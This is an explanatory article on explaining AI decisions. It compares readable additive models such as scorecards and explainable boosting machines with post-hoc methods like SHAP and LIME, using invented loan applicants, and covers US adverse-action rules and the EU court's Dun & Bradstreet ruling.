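# Explaining AI decisions: models that decide on named axes and explanations added afterwards

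## What it means to explain a decision

Explaining an AI decision means saying why a model produced a particular output for a particular case, such as why a lender's software refused an applicant or why a hospital's system flagged a scan. Banks, hospitals, employers and courts use such models, and the people affected want reasons, as do regulators and the firms' own risk staff. Some researchers design the model so that a person can read the reasons directly from its computation. Others train whichever model predicts best, then use a separate method to explain its output. Work on explaining finished models became a field, called "explainable AI", after DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, launched a programme on it in 2016.

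### One refusal, explained twice

Ana, an invented applicant, asks for a loan from a lender that scores people on how many of their last 24 monthly payments they made on time and on their yearly income. Everyone starts with 20 points. Each on-time payment adds 2 points and each thousand euros of income adds 1. The lender approves anyone with 90 or more. Ana made 15 payments on time and earns 30,000 euros, so she gets 20 + 30 + 30 = 80, and the lender turns her down.

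Payment history and income are *named axes* here: scales with human-readable names on which the model places every case, and whose values it uses in deciding. Ana's *position* on the payment axis is 15. Any model of this kind has the form

score = b + w₁a₁(x) + w₂a₂(x) + … + wₙaₙ(x)

where x is the case, meaning everything the model receives about Ana; aⱼ(x) is her position on axis j; wⱼ is the weight of that axis, the number of points that one step along it is worth; and b is the constant that everyone starts with. To say why Ana fell short, the lender also needs a *baseline*, a reference case to compare her with. Suppose the average applicant has 21 on-time payments and earns 35,000 euros, which makes 97 points. Ana is 17 points below that, 12 because of her payments and 5 because of her income. Such a list of contributions is an *attribution*.

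The formula doesn't specify where the positions come from. The lender can copy income from a payslip, but a model that identifies birds partly by wing colour receives only a photograph, so a neural network has to estimate the colour before the sum can be computed. The sum is equally readable in both cases, but nobody can read how the network arrived at its colour estimate, a₁(x), and any error in that estimate carries into the sum.

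Another lender feeds several hundred facts about Ana into a neural network, which is an *opaque model*. The network puts her risk of default at 31%, and the lender refuses anyone above 25%. Rudin's definition of an opaque model, one of more than a dozen definitions in *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026), covers functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and functions that a company keeps secret, so the points system would also be opaque if its lender hid the weights. To give Ana a reason, the second lender uses a *post-hoc explanation* method such as SHAP, which runs the network many times with some of her details swapped for other people's. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes SHAP's output as each feature's contribution to the difference between the actual prediction and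 the average one. If the average risk is 15%, SHAP might attribute 9 of the 16 percentage points of difference to Ana's payment history, 4 to her income and 3 to everything else.

Both letters to Ana now list payments first and income second. One letter gives the terms of the sum that decided her case, while the other gives estimates from a second procedure.

The distinction between the two kinds is less clear than this suggests. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, point out that a decision tree can be fully open to inspection and still too large for anyone to follow. They also note that some explanations from a separate algorithm are fully accurate about the model. Their example is a *counterfactual explanation*, such as "with five more on-time payments we would have approved you." Anyone can confirm this by running the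 model again, though it covers only Ana's case and only that change.

### Four things the letter might mean

"Your payment history was the main reason." Someone who writes this to Ana could be asserting any of four things:

1. What the model computed: her payments pulled the score further below the baseline than her income did.
2. How the output would change under an *intervention*, that is, if someone altered an input and ran the model again: with more on-time payments, she would pass.
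3. What causes the outcome in the world: missing payments leads people to default.
4. Whether the decision was justified: the lender was right to refuse her on this ground.

At the first lender, the statements about computation and intervention are both true. Five more payments would bring Ana to exactly 90. But suppose she missed nine payments because her bank botched a standing order. Those missed payments are then no evidence of whether she will repay, and the refusal is hard to defend even though the account of the model is completely correct.

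Explaining how a model computed an output also differs from explaining how the output would change if an input changed. Imagine a model whose only input is income. Attribution methods commonly require the contributions to add up to the gap between this output and the baseline's, so income receives the whole gap. If the estimated risk is the same at the actual and baseline incomes, say 30,000 and 35,000 euros, income gets a zero, even if the risk is much higher at 32,000. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows more generally that a positive attribution does not imply that raising the feature raises the output, and that a zero does not imply that the output is independent of the feature. Even in the points system, Ana's payments have an attribution of −12, while one more payment is worth 2. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists confusing those two numbers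 among the errors found in published applied papers.

An explanation can also predict a decision correctly while misdescribing how the model made it. A clerk who tells Ana that the model requires 20 on-time payments correctly predicts what five more would do for her. But the model has no such threshold, and someone earning 40,000 euros passes with 15.

Even a report of what the opaque model computed depends on a choice. When SHAP swaps Ana's income for another person's, it can leave her other facts alone or also change those that usually go with income. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the first option describes the model, the second describes the data, and the right choice depends on the application.

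The easiest mistake is probably to treat a fact about the model as a fact about the world. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan model for which LIME, another post-hoc method, highlights the applicant's age. Age may have no relation to default. The model may be using it to subtract age-related variation from other inputs that do predict default. So age can matter to the model without affecting repayment. Conversely, losing a job can cause a default even if the model has no information about employment.

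A change to the model's input is not advice either. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that an attribution does not show a refused applicant what to do, and that ordinary methods may give high scores to a group of correlated features when changing one of them would help most. If Ana takes a night job to raise her income and starts forgetting her bills, her positions on both income and bill payment change.

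In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, the philosopher John Zerilli argues that an explanation does not by itself justify a decision. An explanation of a loan refusal lets someone who already knows the standards of prudent and lawful lending assess the refusal, but it does not show that the refusal meets those standards. A lender may also be right to refuse a person who cannot repay and still give the wrong reason in the letter.

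### Faithful, plausible, and well labelled

Ana can judge whether the letter sounds right. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Faithfulness* is how accurately the explanation reflects the way the model reached its output. They say the worst case may be a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that is untrue of the model.

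Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a hypothetical system to show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model. The system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would follow the model at the right moments and do better at their task, even though none of the highlights would accurately explain the model's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings of explanations.

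The remaining way to check an explanation is to run the model, but the result can depend on the test. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone with late payments or a low income. Ana has both, but her refusal letter cites only the late payments. If an auditor blanks out everything except the late payments, the model still refuses her, so the explanation passes a test called sufficiency. If only the late payments are blanked out, the model still refuses her because of her low income, so the explanation fails a test called comprehensiveness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two tests can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that an auditor has to justify the choice of test from the setting. Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree. An explanation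 that simplifies a model loses information, so a critic will always find some input where it differs from the model.

An explanation can also predict the output correctly but misdescribe the variables behind it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Guide Labs, distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness in its formal conditions for readable models. *Causal faithfulness* means that the explanation correctly predicts how the output changes when someone changes the variables it cites. For example, if the weights imply that five more payments add 10 points, the score rises by 10 when the model is run with five more payments. *Semantic faithfulness* means that a variable's name correctly describes what it encodes. The paper's example is a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Changing the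 variable moves the output as predicted, but a reader who sees only "sports" does not know what moved it. Extra information like this is called *leakage*.

How a model obtains its positions matters because of leakage, where a position carries information that its name doesn't cover. A figure named "income" and copied from a payslip is just income. But if a network estimates Ana's "spending discipline" from her bank transactions, the estimate may also encode her neighbourhood, through the shops she uses, and the sum won't show it.

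### Who checks, and what they can see

An *auditor* is anyone who checks a system or its explanations on behalf of others: a bank's internal validation team, a regulator, a court, an outside researcher, or an AI agent working for one of them. Their access largely determines what they can establish.

Many people who examine a model see only its outputs. They can submit invented applicants, change one detail at a time and record the decisions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the necessary minimum and credits it with two advantages, that the same procedure works on any kind of model and that a model, unlike a hiring panel, is easy to question repeatedly. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) stress that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but cannot rule one out without further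 assumptions.

Other auditors receive an explanation with each output. Honest explanations can help a great deal, as *XAudit* (2022) shows for counterfactual explanations of linear models. Suppose an auditor asks the first lender for the smallest change that would reverse Ana's refusal, counting one payment or 1,000 euros as one unit of distance. The answer is four more on-time payments and 2,000 euros more income. In an additive model, the shortest path across the decision line runs in the direction of the weights, so the auditor can infer from the ratio of 4 to 2 that a payment counts twice as much as 1,000 euros.

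We can't safely assume the lender is honest when its interests differ from Ana's. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that a provider can pick whichever of many explanations for the same decision suits it, without being detected. An auditor could try to catch this by collecting many decisions and checking their explanations against each other, but *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) proves that this can take an impractically large number of queries, particularly when the model has many inputs.

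Access to the internals means being able to inspect and alter the model's weights and internal activity. An auditor could then check whether the "spending discipline" estimate contains information about the neighbourhood. Finding it would show only that the information is present, so to learn whether the decision depends on it, the auditor has to change it and run the model again. Such access is mostly limited to insiders. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) lists it as available to a company's own auditors and possibly to its contractual partners. Even insiders may get only part of it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes giving generalist auditors policies and records, and letting only technical evaluators work with model weights, in rooms with no outside network connection.

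How much access to a model's internals helps an audit depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks to act as auditors and varied their access, number of queries and size. More queries and computing power helped more than deeper access when the task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another.

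### Two camps

Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for readable models, and disputed that these must predict less well. Hatherley and colleagues quote her argument against post-hoc explanation, which is that an explanation completely faithful to the original model would equal that model, so nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the person relying on it may not know where. Defenders of post-hoc methods accept that the explanations are imperfect, but ask what they are for. Zerilli notes that nobody demands brain scans of a town council that has banned tall buildings. Two or three considerations that weighed with the majority are enough to assess the ban, provided they also allow good predictions of what the council would do in other cases. He thinks the same standard will often be enough for machines. Sheh and Monteath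 (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, distinguish explanations by their use. A plausible story may be enough for the owner of a service robot that took an odd route, whereas an accident investigation needs an explanation drawn from the process that made the decision.

Experiments on people give mixed evidence about whether explanations help. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they also saw which image regions had influenced the system. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased model with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help the clinicians notice the bias. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, neither result shows whether the explanations were faithful.

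In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) argue that neither designers of readable models nor researchers who add explanations afterwards give adequate assurance that their explanations are faithful. Designers of readable models point to the architecture, but often only part of it is readable. In older language models with "attention", for example, the output rests on a weighted sum, and researchers read the weights as the importance of each word. But the values being weighted come from an opaque network that may already have mixed the words together. Researchers who add explanations afterwards keep proposing methods that others then debunk, and without any guarantee of faithfulness, nobody could recognise a faithful method. Madsen and colleagues approve of a company choosing a model because people can read it, as long as the company also measures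 whether the explanations are faithful.

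## A credit score and the reasons for refusal

Lenders used readable models long before the term "explainable AI" existed. The usual one is the points scorecard, and Ana's first lender used a simple version of it. Anybody who has the table of points can redo the sum, but the sum doesn't determine which axis was the main reason for a refusal.

### How a scorecard gets its points

Developers estimate the points from old loans. They begin by cutting each characteristic into categories. Credit use, the share of available credit that someone has drawn, might become "below 30%", "30 to 80%" and "above 80%". Each category receives a *weight of evidence*, which compares how common it is among people who defaulted and among people who repaid:

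weight of evidence = ln(share of defaulters in the category ÷ share of repayers in the category)

If 30% of defaulters and 10% of repayers had used more than 80% of their credit limit, that category gets a value of ln(30/10), or about 1.10. A category equally common in both groups gets 0.

Adding these weights directly would count some of the risk twice, because people who use up their credit often pay late as well. So the developer fits a logistic regression, a model in which the log-odds of default, ln(p/(1 − p)) where p is the probability of default, are a weighted sum. The regression gives each characteristic a coefficient that allows for the others. With a coefficient of 0.8, heavy credit use adds 0.8 × 1.10 = 0.88 to the log-odds. The developer then converts the log-odds into points and flips the sign, so that more points mean less risk. On a scale where each additional 20 points halves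 the odds of default, heavy credit use lowers the score by about 25 points.

That deduction is the same for every applicant. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) points out that credit use of 85% gets the same weight of evidence in a fifteen-year file with no missed payments as in a two-year file with recent arrears.

### From points to curves

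A *generalised additive model* keeps the sum but replaces the categories with curves. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced these models in the 1980s. The form is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where E[y] is the expected outcome (here the probability of default), g converts it to a convenient scale such as log-odds, β₀ is a constant, and fⱼ is a curve giving the contribution of axis j at each position. A scorecard is the special case in which every curve is a staircase. A risk officer can print the curves and see, say, that risk climbs steeply between 70% and 90% credit use and then levels off.

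The *explainable boosting machine*, developed at Microsoft Research, is a recent method for learning such curves. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes the training. The algorithm takes the features in turn. For each one, it fits a small decision tree, using only that feature, to the errors the model still makes, and adds the tree to that feature's curve. It repeats the procedure on different subsamples and averages the curves. The finished model is a set of lookup tables, which can include two-dimensional tables for pairwise terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ). A table over credit use and account age can penalize 85% credit use more heavily when the account is new, which a plain scorecard can't do.

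Liyanage and Thayasivam report benchmark results as AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For predicting income from census data, the explainable boosting machine scores 0.928, XGBoost (a popular boosted-tree program with no readability constraint) 0.927 and logistic regression 0.907. On card fraud, the explainable boosting machine and XGBoost both score 0.981. On heart disease, the readable model scores 0.898 and XGBoost 0.851. None of these datasets is about loan defaults, but the results show no sign that readability greatly reduces accuracy on tables of this kind.

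They also tuned the census model with a penalty for predicting high incomes at different rates for men and women. Sex fell from the fourth most important feature to the tenth, and the AUROC barely moved. So two readable models can be about equally accurate on the same data and give different reasons, each true of its own model. (The census data also record whether someone is a husband or a wife, so a lower score for "sex" doesn't show that the model has stopped using the information.)

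Even a neural network can produce a curve. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, train a separate small network for each rating factor and each chosen pair of factors. They want a pricing model to show exactly how each factor and interaction affects the price, to rank the factors and to use few of them. They don't require anyone to understand the networks' parameters, which is reasonable because a network with one input produces one curve that a person can see in full.

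### Three baselines, three reasons

Ben, another invented applicant, scores 60 points on payment history, 50 on credit use and 30 on account age. His total is 140 and the pass mark is 165. The lender has to tell him the main reason, so it needs a baseline to subtract his points from.

| Axis | Ben | Maximum | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
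| Payment history | 60 | 100 | 40 | 80 | **20** | 68 | 8 |
| Credit use | 50 | 120 | **70** | 60 | 10 | 52 | 2 |
| Account age | 30 | 60 | 30 | 45 | 15 | 48 | **18** |

Compared with the maximum, Ben's main problem is credit use. Compared with the average applicant, his main problem is payment history, and credit use matters least. Compared with people who only just passed, it is account age, because their payment records and credit use are nearly as weak as Ben's, but their accounts are old enough for them to pass.

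All nine shortfalls are correct, and the model is completely open, so inspecting it further won't settle which column to use. Comparing Ben with the maximum shows where he missed the most points, which favours any axis with a lot of points on offer (the average applicant misses 60 on credit use). Comparing him with the average of all applicants shows where he is unusual. The last column shows what separates him from the people the lender barely accepted.

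The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, require US lenders to state their principal reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer-finance regulator, publishes the official commentary on the rule. Its *Comment for 1002.9* names two acceptable baselines: the average score on each factor among applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, and the average among all applicants. It also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to either, but it doesn't mention measuring from the maximum score. A lender that did so would struggle to meet the similarity test in a case like Ben's, where the top reason under that method comes last under both approved methods. But the two approved methods also give different results from each other, and the lender may choose between them.

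For Ben, the choice of baseline might affect only the order of the list, because his scorecard has only three axes and the commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. If the scorecard had a dozen axes, the baseline would also determine which ones he isn't told about.

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a baseline close to the cutoff. A refusal notice explains why the lender refused someone rather than approving them, and one of its purposes is to show people where they fell short. Comparing them with a barely adequate applicant shows this better than comparing them with an excellent one.

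### Dividing a joint effect

Suppose Ben's lender switches to boosted trees, a model made of hundreds of small decision trees. Each tree corrects the errors of the ones before it and can use several facts at once. Credit use may now add little risk to a clean record and a lot to a poor one. The model has no points table to subtract from, so the lender uses SHAP to produce the shortfalls.

SHAP rests on the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. Here the team members are the facts about Ben, and the winnings are the difference between his output and the baseline's. Start with the baseline's facts, switch them to Ben's one at a time, and note how far the output moves at each switch. The movement depends on which facts have already changed, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

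φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of facts that leaves out j. |S| is the size of the group and n is the number of facts. v(S) is the output when the facts in S have Ben's values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in S come before j.

Suppose a model is f(a, b) = ab, where a is 1 for someone who has paid late and b is 1 for someone with high credit use. It adds a unit of risk only when both are true. Ben is at (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). If a changes to 1 first, the output stays at 0 until b changes too, so the whole increase is attributed to b. If b changes first, it is attributed to a. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/2. Yet if Ben fixed either problem alone, the output would fall from 1 to 0, a change of 1 rather than 1/2.

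A second model adds the unit of risk when either problem is present. The fact that switches first raises the output to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each again receives 1/2. But fixing only one problem leaves the output at 1. The two models give Ben identical attributions, so advice to fix just one problem, based on those attributions, would help him only under the first model.

Additive models don't have this problem. Whatever group S has already switched, the contributions of all the other facts appear in both v(S ∪ {j}) and v(S) and cancel, which leaves

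v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) = fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(bⱼ)

where xⱼ is Ben's position and bⱼ the baseline's. Every order gives the same number, so the average is that number too, and it equals the change in output from resetting fact j alone. On Ben's old scorecard, with all applicants as the baseline, the calculation simply returns the shortfalls of 20, 10 and 15 points. The gap comes back as soon as an explainable boosting machine includes a pairwise term, though a reader can at least look the joint effect up in its table.

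When a method splits a joint effect between two facts, the refusal notice can omit a fact that mattered a lot. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing refusal reasons by Shapley value, measured against an approved reference applicant, and the bank applied for a patent on the method. Shanklin and colleagues test the idea on an invented case. A short credit history and high credit use together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, independently. The Shapley values are 2 each for credit history and credit use, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Correcting the credit-use figure alone would have lowered the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If that figure was a clerical error, nothing in the notice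 would prompt the applicant to check it.

Ranking facts by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. When an applicant has two problems and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one doesn't remove the penalty, so the notice would leave out both. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't offer a replacement rule. They ask the lender to justify using shares of a joint effect to choose which reasons to give an applicant.

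### What stands in for a missing fact

SHAP usually fills in the missing facts from many people instead of one reference applicant, so the formula doesn't fully determine v(S). An *interventional* baseline, which Chen and colleagues call true to the model, draws the missing facts without regard to the fixed ones. A *conditional* baseline, which they call true to the data, draws them only from applicants who share the fixed facts.

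The two baselines give different results for a model that uses only late payments, f(a, b) = a, and ignores credit inquiries, b. Suppose that half of applicants have both and half have neither. The average output is 1/2, and Ben, who has both, gets 1. The interventional baseline treats b as uninformative about a, so late payments get the full 1/2 by which Ben's output exceeds the average, and inquiries get zero. Under the conditional baseline, knowing that Ben has inquiries implies that he paid late. Inquiries therefore raise the expected output from 1/2 to 1 when they come first, as late payments do when they come first. Averaging over the two orders gives each 1/4.

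Under the official commentary, reasons must "relate only to those factors actually scored". This rule favours the interventional baseline, because Ben's inquiries had no effect on his score and so should not appear in the notice. The conditional baseline would also change the explanations for an additive scorecard whenever its axes are correlated, since the cancellation above depends on holding the other facts fixed.

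The interventional baseline is also flawed, because it can create impossible applicants. If it takes the balance from one applicant and the credit use from another, the model may end up scoring someone who has drawn 90% of their credit and owes nothing. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore swap credit limit, balance and credit use as one block. That removes contradictions within a block, though combinations across blocks may still be odd. It also makes the reason less specific, because Ben can't tell from a large value for "revolving credit" whether his balance is too high or his limit too low.

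A conditional comparison is useful for measuring what a fact adds to a forecast once the rest of the file is known. Suppose that people who match Ben on everything except revolving credit default 10% of the time, and that his revolving credit raises the estimate to 20%. The odds go from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, and ln 2.25 is 0.81. Sudjianto and Burakov call this the *conditional weight of evidence*, and they say explicitly that it isn't a reason for refusal. If a file records the same missed payment in two places, each entry has a conditional weight of zero because the other already supplies the information, so a notice based on conditional weights would leave out the missed payment.

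### What the numbers cannot reveal

The two models with identical attributions, one needing both problems and one needing either, are a small instance of a general result that Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. The result covers every attribution method that is *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the gap from the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method common for neural networks.

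The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that some baseline cases lie outside the range of changes in question. It also assumes that the set of models under consideration is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it, which is true of ordinary neural networks.

Suppose an auditor sees only the attributions and wants to know whether a little more income would raise or lower Ben's risk. Any test has a worst-case chance of recognising a "raise" model and another of recognising a "lower" model. By the theorem, these two chances add up to at most 1, the total a coin toss achieves.

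The proof is easiest to follow with income as the only input. Completeness means that the attribution equals the output at Ben's income minus the average output at the baseline incomes. We can draw any curve near Ben's income, rising or falling, then raise or lower it at distant incomes until the average gives the attribution we want. A model that rises near Ben's income and one that falls there can therefore have the same attribution, whatever its value. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because the constructed models respond to only one of them.

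Bilodeau and colleagues also checked whether networks trained on real data behave better than the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets of tables and images. For 20 examples per dataset, they shifted one feature at a time across a range around its value and recorded the model's output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing at finding which direction of change would help and at detecting whether a feature mattered locally. Local methods such as the plain gradient, or LIME, which fits a small linear model around one case, could do better on simple tables, but no method did better on images. The researchers recommend testing the model directly, for example by running it with a higher income to see whether that would help Ben.

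How far this result applies to lending is debatable. It doesn't apply to linear models, where attributions do identify the model's behaviour. A lender can also avoid the second assumption by constraining the model so that predicted risk never rises with income, but then the lender already knows the direction of the effect without SHAP. Boosted trees change in steps, so they don't strictly meet the assumption, but it is easy to draw a version of the same construction with steps.

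The better defence of SHAP is that a refusal notice doesn't have to predict anything. Sudjianto and Burakov treat a reason for refusal as explaining the difference in score between the applicant and a chosen set of people who passed, and a Shapley value is one way to divide up that difference. The commentary partly supports them, since a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". The lender can write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. But somebody who receives "credit use" as a reason will probably conclude that using less credit would help, and by the theorem, that conclusion doesn't follow from a Shapley value.

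### Tests on lending models

The largest public test of these tools on credit data is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a joint project of the non-profit FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford. The researchers used US credit-bureau records from 2009 to 2017 to train a logistic regression, a small neural network, an XGBoost model and a large neural network with hundreds of features. Companies that sell explanation software then named four drivers of refusal for each of 3,000 rejected applicants, and the researchers also tested open-source versions of SHAP and LIME.

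Nobody knew which features drove the refusals, so the study used two indirect tests. The first compares the rejected person with the applicant most similar on the four named features. If those features account for the refusal, the model should usually reject that applicant too. The second improves the rejected person's values on the four features and runs the model again. The table gives the averages for the complex models.

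| Source of the four drivers | Lookalikes the model accepts | Rejected applicants it approves after the change |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| Four random features | 33% | 2% |

SHAP's drivers clearly carry information about the model, while LIME's are barely better than random ones. Tools that ranked features by size regardless of sign did worse than those that picked the largest positive values. Ignoring the sign can put a fact that helped the applicant among the reasons for refusal. On the logistic regression, the gap between SHAP and LIME was smaller, with 8% accepted lookalikes for all SHAP tools together and 18% for LIME.

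In the second column, improving the four drivers identified by even the best tool got only 15% of applicants approved. Blattner and colleagues give several explanations, including that many applicants were far from the threshold and that any four features have limited influence in a model with hundreds. The lookalike test is also easier to pass, because people who match on four features tend to match on correlated ones too. So a notice can name features that matter, yet most people who improve them would still be refused. The study didn't test how lenders turn features into the phrases used in refusal letters, such as "insufficient income", and the data provider had masked some feature descriptions.

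Newer work has concentrated on whether the reasons are stable. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) warns that reasons which vary a lot each time a lender recalibrates its model create a compliance risk. Sudjianto and Burakov show how some of that variation can arise. If recalibration only rescales and shifts the log-odds, every attribution against a fixed set of reference applicants grows or shrinks by the same factor, so the top reason stays the same. But if a lender compares people with "applicants just past the cutoff", recalibration may change who belongs to that group.

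Their simulation shows that the main reason for a refusal can depend on the comparison group. They generated artificial credit files, trained boosted trees on them, refused the riskiest 20% and compared each refused applicant with 50 who had narrowly passed. One refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency and credit use of 53%. When this applicant was compared with 50 near-passers picked at random, the main reason was delinquency. When the comparison used the 50 near-passers most similar according to the trees, who had comparable payment problems and average credit use of 27%, the main reason was revolving credit. A lender that uses near-passers as its baseline must therefore still choose which ones. This single simulated case shows that the main reason can change, but not how often it does.

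### What US lenders still have to say

Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976. A lender must either state specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Under section 1002.9(b)(2) of Regulation B, it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The lender may not leave out a principal factor, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant wouldn't see how it relates to creditworthiness.

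Some of these rules concern decisions that no explanation of the model can cover. If a lender automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy, it has to give the bankruptcy as the reason, whatever SHAP would have attributed to the other facts. If it buys a credit score from another firm, it still has to explain its own refusal, and listing the factors that lowered the score isn't enough.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders' duty to give specific reasons applies in full even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. It also reminds lenders to validate the accuracy of any post-hoc explanation method they use but, as Blattner and colleagues note, doesn't say how.

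In a second circular, issued in September 2023, the bureau warned that ticking a box on Regulation B's sample checklist of common reasons is enough only if the box states the specific and principal reason. A lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop can't just write "purchasing history". It would probably have to disclose the type of shop, its location or the goods. The law-firm blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor objected that the bureau's own forms use phrases as broad as "unable to verify income", so the circular held unusual data to a stricter standard than ordinary credit-bureau data. The blog also observed that nothing in the guidance was really specific to AI.

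The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with much of its other guidance. The statute, Regulation B and the official commentary on reasons stayed in force. According to Shanklin and colleagues, a final rule in 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, under which a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its results, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The rule kept the ban on treating applicants differently on protected grounds and the duty to give reasons. A lender with an opaque model must therefore still give accurate reasons, but it no longer has the bureau's explicit reminder to validate the method that produces them.

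## A phone contract refused in Vienna

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because she had failed an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a firm that specialises in them. The dispute went to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, whose ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what an explanation of an automated decision must contain in the EU.

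US lenders must give their principal reasons for refusing credit. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) instead entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision seriously affects them. Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer, whom the judges called CK, a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score showed very good credit standing, yet the phone company had turned her down as not creditworthy.

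In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR. The company still told CK nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already told her enough. CK sued again. The Vienna court that heard her case had to work out exactly what information the company had to give her, so it appointed an expert.

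### What the expert asked for

The expert thought that CK needed at least four things:

- the personal data that the company had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the formula that produced the score;
- the value she received on each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value.

This is more or less a scorecard. The factors are named axes, the values are CK's positions on them, and the intervals work like categories such as "30 to 80% credit use". With all four items, CK could redo the sum.

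She still couldn't be sure that it was the right sum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company rates her 1 out of 10 for her address, 10 for her age and 10 for her sex. Equal weights give her a score of 7, while weights of 80% for address and 10% each for age and sex give 0.8 + 1 + 1 = 2.8. If the company used the second set of weights but told her they were 80% for address and 20% for age, she would get 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 as well, so she couldn't tell from her score that the company had also used her sex.

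Other people's scores can expose the false formula. Someone with 10 for address, 10 for age and 1 for sex gets 9.1 under the real formula and 10 under the false one. The expert therefore also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. For this check, the list would have to show the values behind each score, which are other people's personal data.

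### What the Court required

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that people have a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result in their own case. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must be able to understand how the company used that data. A company can't avoid this by arguing that its system is complicated. The judges derived the right from the right to contest an automated decision, which is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for the decision.

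The Court also held that sending CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. So the expert's second item wouldn't be enough on its own. The Court quoted official guidelines under which a company doesn't necessarily have to disclose its full algorithm.

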